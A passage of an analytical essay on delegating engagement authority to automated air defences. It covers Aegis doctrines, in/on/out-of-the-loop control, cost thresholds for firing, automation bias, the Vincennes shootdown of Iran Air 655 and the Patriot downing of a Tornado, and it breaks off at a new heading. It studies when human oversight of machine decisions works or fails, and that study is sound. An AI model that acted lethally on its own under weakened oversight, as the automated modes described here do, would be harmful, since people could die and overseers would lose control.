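# Delegating neutralization authority to machines: lessons from Aegis, Patriot and Dead Hand

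## What it means to let a defence act without a person

Air and missile defences find and destroy incoming aircraft, missiles and drones. Since the 1970s, engineers have built some that can run entirely by computer, from the first radar echo to the launch of an interceptor, and armed forces have let a few of them do so in combat. Neutralization authority is the permission to destroy, disable or block a suspected threat. Soldiers and engineers had to decide how much of it to give to machines long before modern AI, and their successes and accidents are on record.

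Militaries give machines some of this authority to save time. If an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has 67 seconds to identify it and decide what to do, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. Waiting for a person may delay the defence too long, but acting without one may mean hitting an airliner or a friendly jet that an officer would have recognized with another half minute.

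The same choice arises with an AI shield, a proposed defence in which AI would detect dangerous acts or weapons and act to stop them without a person approving each action. Since AI shields are still proposals, the older defences are the closest evidence of how they might perform.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace how computers took over air defence work. Early anti-aircraft gunners put up a "curtain of steel" and hardly coordinated with neighbouring batteries. In the 1950s, the long-range bomber pushed armies towards guided missiles, which cost too much to fire that way. Commanders now had to pick one unit to fire one or two missiles at each target, and keep those missiles away from their own fighters. Computers were well suited to this sorting problem. The U.S. Army's Missile Minder system recommended which battery should engage which threat.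 Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, carried some of that decision logic inside the weapon itself.

### From radar contact to interception

An engagement starts when a radar detects an object. Software joins the successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. The track is then classified by type, such as aeroplane or ballistic missile, and identified as friend, unknown or hostile. A crew can get one of these right and the other wrong. The next steps are the decision whether to fire, under rules of engagement that set out when a unit may use its weapons, and the launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years' work on the Patriot system, adds a last step, in which the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

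Much of the identification depends on IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A ship or ground station sends out a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can break or carry the wrong code, and an airliner cannot answer the military's encrypted signal at all. A 1991 U.S. Navy training manual, quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not reply. If time was short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

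People can be involved in any of these steps, or in none. On warships with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's combat system for air defence, the crew can hand over the steps one at a time by switching on sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. With all of them off, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, a sailor identifies each track by hand from its position, speed, radio emissions and IFF reply. One doctrine automatically sends an IFF query to everything inside a chosen area. Another assigns the identity. A third, Drop-Track, removes tracks from the display if they fit preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. Auto SM picks out the threatening targets and prompts the crew to engage them manually. Under Auto-Special, the last step, the ship fires on its own at anything that meets the set parameters, unless someone halts it.

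Drop-Track deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a person's place in the sequence determines which mistakes they can catch. Someone who reviews every shot can refuse a bad one, but cannot respond to a real threat that software removed from the screen two steps earlier.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a person in the loop, the system acts only if that person approves. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. With people out of the loop, it acts and no one can step in. A practical test is what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a cut cable. With a person in the loop, the system holds fire, while in the other two arrangements it still fires.

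The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a finer, ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion, and so is on the loop. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator learns afterwards.

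American policy divides the scale differently. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop the engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" with supervised autonomous weapons. These definitions may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

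Both kinds of human role can involve less than their names suggest. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the directive if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks the targets and chooses when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The person in the loop may therefore approve a shot without having done any of the work of identifying the target.

The main weakness of on-the-loop control is the lack of time to intervene. Hawley considers the steps of a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for people to take part directly, so the computer has to run them while the crew watches. U.S. air and missile defences have been required for decades to be under "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience nobody ever clearly defined the term, and officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement.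 A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it and understands the situation well enough to use it well.

### The arming decision

Someone first has to put a system into a mode that lets it act by itself. This is the arming decision, and some people who have written the rules for these weapons think it matters more than anything that happens at the console afterwards.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the example of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected U.S. Navy ships at close range since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, argues that automatic mode still involves human judgment because a commander authorized the gun's use to defend the ship and an operator changed the mode. The directive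 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz argues for dropping the loop vocabulary altogether because it implies continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons, such as unguided shells, lack once fired.

The argument is sound as far as responsibility goes, because a named officer armed the gun and can answer for it. But the officer judged how likely an attack was, what else was flying nearby and how long the automatic mode should stay on. Nobody judged the particular object that the gun later fired at. The arming decision can stand in for that judgment only while events stay inside the operating envelope, meaning the targets, places, times and conditions for which engineers designed and tested automatic action. U.S. Department of Defense policy includes a version of this limit, requiring a system to complete its engagements within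 a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. This helps less with changes in what other aircraft are present than with limits on time and area, which a designer can specify in advance.

Two owners of the same hardware can also make different choices about arming it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly an entire mission with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive described the operator as making the final decision on each target. One needs to know a machine's settings and its crew's orders, as well as its specifications, to tell how much authority it has.

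### Two errors and a threshold for firing

A defence can fail in two ways. A false engagement is an attack on something that was not a threat, and is called fratricide, or friendly fire, if the victim belongs to one's own side or an ally. A miss is a failure to stop a real threat, including one the defence never fires at. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a battery that never fires avoids all false engagements. The U.S. Department of Defense rules out that solution by defining minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

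How sure should a defender be, then, before firing? Write L_F for the harm of a false engagement, L_M for the harm of a miss, and q for the probability that the contact is a real threat. Firing does harm only if the contact is harmless, so the expected harm of firing is (1 - q)L_F. Holding fire does harm only if the threat is real, so the expected harm of holding is qL_M. Firing is the better choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, and a line of algebra turns that into

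q > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

This is a standard result about decisions under uncertainty. Elkan (2001) worked out the general rule for computer classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in the same form, with the costs of false positives and false negatives in place of L_F and L_M.

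Suppose a false engagement does 2 units of harm and a miss does 30, because the miss sinks a ship. The threshold for firing is then a 2/32, or about 6%, probability that the contact is hostile. Just above that threshold, the rule favours firing even though the contact is almost fifteen times likelier to be harmless than hostile. This follows from counting a miss as fifteen times worse than a false engagement, though many people will find it hard to accept. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the two numbers are swapped, it rises to about 94%.

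So the right threshold depends on where the defence is and what it is defending. It can differ from one contact to the next, if one is on an airline route and another is not. Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s, is near one extreme. It was meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where, as Hawley puts it, "all bets are off" and the tolerance for risk is very high. Nuclear retaliation is near the other extreme, because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war. The 2022 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Horowitz treats this commitment as the exception to the case against loop language.

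The formula rests on two simplifications that matter in practice. The first is that the interceptor always works. If it works only half the time, firing prevents only half the harm of a miss, and with the same invented numbers the threshold rises from 6% to 2/17, about 12%. The second, more serious simplification is that q is known. If radar interference produces a track with no object behind it, the software may give that track a high probability of being a missile, and the rule will then call for firing at it. Even a high threshold will not prevent this if q is wrong by enough.

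### When a human check is worth the delay

A person can correct a wrong q by drawing on information the machine lacks, such as a flight schedule or a call to the next ship, but this takes time. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed using expected value to decide whether a human or a machine should do the job. Their method estimates how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, assigns a value to each outcome, and accounts for how common real failures are. In defence, a person more commonly reviews what the machine proposes, and the same method can be used to evaluate that arrangement.

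Call every contact that the machine would fire at an alarm, and let p be the share of alarms that are real threats. The check does good through its catch rate, h, the share of false engagements that the person prevents. It does harm through its review loss, r, the share of real threats that get through because the person delayed or vetoed the response. Per alarm, the check saves (1 - p)hL_F and costs prL_M. It pays when

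(1 - p)hL_F > prL_M

This example keeps the invented harms of 2 and 30 and assumes, again with invented figures, that 80% of alarms are real and that the person catches half of the false ones. The check then prevents an average harm of 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20 per alarm. If it lets through 2% of real threats, it adds a harm of 0.8 × 0.02 × 30 = 0.48, and the defender is better off without it. If it lets through 0.5%, the added harm falls to 0.12 and the check is worth having. The break-even point is one real threat lost in every 120.

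The check is not worthwhile here with a review loss of 2% and a catch rate of one half, though neither figure looks bad on its own. The result depends just as much on the harms. If the object might be an airliner and L_F is 30 instead of 2, with everything else the same, the saving rises to 3.00 and the check is easily worthwhile at either value of r. The share of alarms that are real also matters, and it falls when attacks are rare.

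How often a person catches the machine's errors depends on whether they really check its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The bias can occur without weapons or AI, as in their example of the British Post Office, where errors in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

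Boredom strengthens the bias at a missile console. Watching a system that is nearly always right is hard mental work, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant through long uneventful periods. If h drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example above while r stays at the favourable half a percent, the saving shrinks to 0.04, against a loss of 0.12. An operator who approves nearly everything still takes up the defender's time, with very little benefit.

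Too little trust in the automation can also cause review loss. Hawley describes operators who stay too close to the loop and give the automation less latitude than the attack demands. Such a crew can be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together. Review loss also depends on the type of control. With a person in the loop, nothing fires without a yes, so an operator who is busy, cut off or dead adds to r. With a person on the loop, r can be close to zero because only a mistaken veto stops a good shot, but h then depends on the operator noticing the error before the interceptor arrives. Giving the operator ten more seconds will usually raise both r and h, so a designer cannot adjust one without affecting the other.

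The inequality excludes the value of having a person who can answer for a death, which for many people is the main reason to want one there. It counts only the shots that the machine proposes, so it leaves out the benefit of a person spotting a threat that the machine missed. It also assumes that a person can only cancel shots, but crews can add false engagements, as the crew of the cruiser Vincennes did in 1988 even though the ship's computer correctly showed the target climbing.

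Still, h and r are the quantities most often left out of arguments about human control. They have to be estimated from what operators did in combat and in experiments, because no specification lists them. Each case, from the Vincennes to the Soviet Perimeter system, gives some evidence on one or both: whether a person had a real chance to catch the mistake, and what harm the pause did or would have done.

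## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

### The Stark and the orders that followed

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew down the Persian Gulf towards the American frigate USS Stark. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a U.S. Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes how the crew responded. An American radar plane alerted them when the fighter was about 200 miles away. At 43 nautical miles (about 80 km), a radar operator noticed that a fire-control radar had locked on to the ship, and asked to send a warning. The officer in charge told him to wait, because the aircraft might still turn away. The pilot fired one Exocet missile at 22.5 nautical miles and a second at 15. The crew broadcast its first warning only after both launches. Both missiles hit before the crew had fired at them or the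 aircraft, and 37 sailors died.

The Stark failed to respond to a real threat, largely because its crew waited. The Iraqi pilot had also misidentified the ship. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said after the committee's inquiry that Iraqi pilots normally fired at radar blips without looking at the ship, and that this pilot reported hearing no radio warning.

The Navy then revised its rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarized them a year later in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report. He wrote that commanders did not have to wait until they were shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Standing orders for the Gulf included the statement "We do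 not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

A captain still had to identify an aircraft positively before engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But crews had to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Their orders also described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that would seem to operate normally until it struck. This made it hard for crews to recognize an innocent aircraft, since a suicide pilot might also fly like an airliner.

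### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

The cruiser USS Vincennes joined the Gulf force in May 1988. The Navy sent it mainly to counter Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles, which could reach ships in the Strait of Hormuz within seconds. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar, computers and missile launchers.

The start of the sequence was the most automated. The radar detected aircraft and tracked many at once. The computers gave each one a track number, sent it IFF queries every minute, and merged the ship's own tracks with those received from other ships and aircraft over a radio data link called Link 11. They recorded all of this on tape, along with which buttons the operators pressed. The ship's doctrine could authorize automatic engagement, according to a 1991 manufacturer's description that Dotterway cites, but the tapes from 3 July 1988 show that people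 carried out the engagement by hand.

Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its operators could not judge a contact's size from the radar, and Crowe wrote that identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment". The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed where every track was, where it was heading and how the crew had labelled it. The screens could not show altitude as it changed. To find an aircraft's altitude, someone had to select its track at a console, which sailors called hooking it, and read a number from a small text panel. Finding out whether the aircraft was climbing took at least two readings, and someone had to remember the first.

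### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and one group fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery approached the boats at high speed. When two of the boats turned towards the ships, Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes asked for and received permission to fire. Both ships opened fire at 10:13 local time.

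Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late for a short flight across the Gulf to Dubai. Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The flight's route, a marked airway 20 miles wide, passed almost directly over the Vincennes, whose radar picked up the aircraft at a range of 47 miles and an altitude of 900 feet.

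The sailor responsible for identifying the contact checked an airline timetable. According to Dotterway, he ruled out Flight 655 because the contact had left too late. The same timetable showed no other airliner leaving Bandar Abbas until 12:40, which made a delayed Flight 655 the obvious civilian candidate, but he does not seem to have drawn that conclusion.

The sailor's IFF set then showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was transmitting only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. Fogarty traced the mistake to the range gate, which determines the distance from which the set accepts replies. The gate did not follow a hooked track automatically, so after the sailor hooked the aircraft over the airfield, the gate stayed there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. The weather that day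 carried radio waves unusually far along the sea surface, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query meant for the airliner. The main Aegis computers, which matched IFF replies to tracks separately, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence staff had reported a fighter, though the staff denied it. At 10:21 the Vincennes crew told their headquarters in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander there had no live data to check this against. He agreed, but told the crew to warn the aircraft first.

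The warnings had begun at 40 miles. Five went out on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, the last of these from another frigate, USS Sides, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress channel because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The messages also didn't clearly identify his aircraft. Some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and the others gave a course, speed and position that he would have had to recognize as his own.

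Around this time an officer jumped up and told the captain that the contact was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. When the contact reached 20 miles, he held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar from it. He ordered the crew to illuminate it with a fire-control radar. A fighter pilot would have noticed that signal, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it.

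When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on air tracks, began calling out that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The officer at the captain's side passed this on as fact, saying that the aircraft had left its route and was diving at the ship with increasing speed. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing steadily. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

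Estimates of how long Rogers had to decide vary with the starting point. Crowe put it at less than five minutes. Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought Rogers really had only the last minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Within that distance, the ship's missiles were less likely to work, and Iran's Maverick missiles could already reach the ship.

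The missiles launched 17 seconds after the captain turned the key. The air-warfare coordinator had kept pressing "Engage" when the computer required him to select a weapon. The missile operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times before the coordinator completed the step that enabled it. None of these delays led anyone to recheck the altitude. The first missile struck at 10:24:43, when the airliner was eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still inside its airway. All 290 people on board died. Twenty-five minutes later, the crew of the Vincennes was still reporting that it had shot down an F-14.

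### Where the descent came from

Dotterway compared the recorded altitudes with the ones that crew members recalled afterwards. A selection follows.

| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 miles | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 20 miles | 10,000 ft | 9,000 and 10,500 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 and 10,000 ft |
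| 8 miles | 13,500 ft | 6,500 to 7,000 ft |

The altitudes people recalled are fairly close to the tapes until the aircraft was 20 miles away, and then they diverge. Some of the low figures may be memories of a later moment, since Fogarty noted that the aircraft passed through 7,800 feet while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit. But this cannot explain the reports of descent that several people heard before the captain fired.

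Fogarty attributed the crew's errors to stress and expectation. He had consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The crew had several reasons to expect a fighter. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. In the previous month, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. The ship was also turning hard at 30 knots to aim a working gun at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room.

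This account explains why the errors all made the contact look more dangerous. It is hard to test, because the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining a mistake already known. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer confused range with altitude. At that point the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers, and the range was falling.

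The displays made either mistake harder to notice. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending. This might well have helped Rogers, who was mostly following the gunboats and relied on others to read out the air picture. But the officer advising Rogers had a console in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people and found them reliable. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues' account of the machine's output over the output itself.

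Rogers had also rearranged the team for the Gulf. He gave the main air-defence role to this trusted officer, who also had to handle the radio link to headquarters, and put a less experienced officer at the console that usually had that role. In Crist's view, this removed a double check on the petty officers' reports, though Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen that.

Rogers offered a different explanation, based on track numbers. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, while the Sides labelled it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another American ship, far to the south-east, happened to give 4474 to an A-6, a U.S. Navy attack aircraft. A British warship then passed that track into the Vincennes's network. As the airliner neared a range of 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. By his account, an operator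 typed in the number and read out the data for the A-6, which was flying fast and descending.

Some hard evidence supports this. The tapes show that one console on the Vincennes hooked track 4474 for five seconds at about that time, when the track was an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members recalled the approaching contact flying at 445 and 450 knots, but on the tapes the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missile launch. Dotterway concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. Her statistics are weaker evidence than the speeds, because she separated out the recollections that disagreed most with the tapes and showed that they lay on a falling line, which such a selection would tend to produce anyway.

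Fogarty had looked for a mix-up on the data link and found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. That does not refute Rogers, whose account concerns 4474. But nobody has identified the operator who typed the number, and a five-second entry does not prove that the A-6's figures reached the captain. A later article, *The Vincennes incident*, treats the swap as one possible explanation. If the swap happened, the software's silent reuse of a number was partly to blame, though anyone who read the whole panel would have seen a range of 110 miles. The swap would also fit with the stress explanation, because a crew expecting a dive would have been slow to question a report of one.

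### Was the captain's decision reasonable?

Critics have blamed Rogers for handling his ship too aggressively, and the record partly supports them. He took the cruiser towards the gunboats at speed, and it entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. The rules allowed entry only in limited cases, such as pursuing an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. The Navy defended him on the grounds that the boats had fired first and turned towards the American ships, and that his superiors had approved the gunfire after asking whether the boats were leaving. He also held fire when the airliner passed 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would shoot.

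The gun battle explains why the captain had little attention to spare for the aircraft and why a contact from Bandar Abbas looked like part of an Iranian attack. It cannot explain why the crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending. A more cautious captain might still have fired on the same reports, but he would have been less likely to receive them in the middle of a surface fight.

Crowe defended the decision in his endorsement. He accepted that the crew had made mistakes but argued that none was critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He noted that it was closing, had come from a military airfield and did not answer. In his view, Rogers was entitled to connect it with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and "The proof never came." Crowe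 held Iran principally responsible for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

Others in the same chain of command thought the errors might have mattered. Crist also thought Rogers had decided correctly given what he knew, but wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own system. The department punished nobody. Crist had issued one administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, according to a covering memo to the U.S. Department of Defense report.

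Whether a captain acted reasonably on what he was told is a different question from whether the arrangement around him worked. To assess the arrangement, it helps to work out how likely a contact must be to be hostile to justify firing. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would have killed 37 people, as on the Stark, that an airliner carried 290, and that each life counts equally. Firing is then the better choice only if the contact is more than 290/327, or 89%, likely to be hostile. Even if the attack would have killed 290 people, the threshold is 50%. Treating a contact as hostile until proved otherwise implies a much lower threshold than either. That can be justified only by giving far more weight to the ship than to a possible airliner, or by overlooking how many people the airliner might carry.

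The captain of the Sides, 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged that the contact was not a threat, because it was not heading for his ship, an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, and he had detected no fighter radar. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his sailors had identified the contact as a regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember it, and the published timeline does not record anyone passing this on to the Vincennes. The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship and past the Sides. Still, it shows that people in the same waters could assess the contact correctly in the time available.

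### Would an automatic rule have held fire?

Aegis recorded the flight accurately. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily at ordinary airliner speeds, staying inside its airway and transmitting a single Mode III code. This suggests, but does not prove, that the computer would have spared the airliner. It would have held fire under a rule that required a descent, a military IFF reply or a fighter's radar signal before firing. One identification rule loaded on the Vincennes did label enemies automatically, but only among tracks moving at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

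But anyone writing a firing rule in 1988 would have had reasons to reject those requirements. Iranian F-4s had transmitted no IFF code when they threatened American ships that April, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed civil airways. A fighter could fly with its radar off. Crews had orders to prepare for suicide attacks by aircraft that behaved normally. Under a rule that tried to cover these cases, the system might have fired at any track labelled "unknown assumed enemy" that ignored warnings and closed to ten miles. Flight 655 met all of those conditions, so the system would have fired on it even with accurate altitude data.

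The label came from an order written by people, and software would have applied it more consistently than the crew did. An automatic rule would probably have avoided the misread IFF reply and the imagined dive. Whether it would have saved the airliner depends on how much evidence the people who wrote it required before firing, and after the attack on the Stark they were under pressure to require little. Fogarty observed that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe had been designed mainly for the open ocean, where a ship has more time and meets fewer airliners, so a rule built on them was not suited to the crowded Gulf, whether a crew or software applied it.

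The shootdown can't be used to estimate the catch rate, because Aegis proposed no engagement. People made the error, and only other people could have caught it. The officer beside Rogers could have looked at his own console, the commander in Bahrain could have refused, and Rogers could have asked the officer who suggested the plane might be an airliner to find out more. But the commander knew only what the ship's crew told him, and the officer beside Rogers was repeating what he heard on the voice circuit. Adding people to a decision raises the catch rate only if they look at the original evidence rather than someone else's interpretation of it.

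Extra time did not help either. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain was still receiving correct altitudes. He sensibly waited more than a minute longer, but the reports became less accurate in that time.

Crews may only rarely add a false engagement of their own, but they encounter many harmless contacts. Controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week of July 1988, or about 92,000 a year at that pace. If each flight had passed one crew under this kind of pressure, an error rate of one in 100,000 would have meant roughly one airliner shot down a year. A fair comparison between crews and machines would need both error rates for the same traffic, and a single shootdown is not enough to estimate either.

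## Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the computer itself was wrong, whereas the crew of the Vincennes fifteen years earlier had misread a computer that tracked the airliner correctly. During the American-led invasion that spring, software in the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system twice reported an incoming missile where there was only a friendly jet, and Patriot interceptors destroyed both jets, killing three airmen. Over the same month, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

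### Automatic mode and its origin

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. Batteries report to a battalion command post. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies targets but fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop."

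An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley, an Army psychologist, that the designers had adapted the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, the 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's operators gave permission, the computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly jets and enemy missiles fly in the same airspace and the software has many more chances to confuse them.

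The story rests on one engineer's remark, but there is other evidence of the mismatch. Hawley's early studies found the automatic logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. It also had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement as it unfolded, so the operator could stop a shot but had little control over the steps leading up to it.

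When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to keep up with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no fratricide. According to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training.

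The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot performed in 2003. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries and its allies 22. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The crews followed a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks. Over 30 days they saw nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

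### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

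The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had classified the track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

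A working IFF set would have saved the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not respond to it. Ground staff had checked the set before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the fault.

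Mode 1 could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as friendly. It also thought the poor connection might have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. If so, the late equipment removed both safeguards, even though they looked independent of each other.

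According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on human factors in the system, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Either way, the crew was isolated and had little information to check the system's label against.

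The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, it could have destroyed the radar or killed the crew while they waited.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled.

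### The F-16 and the Hornet

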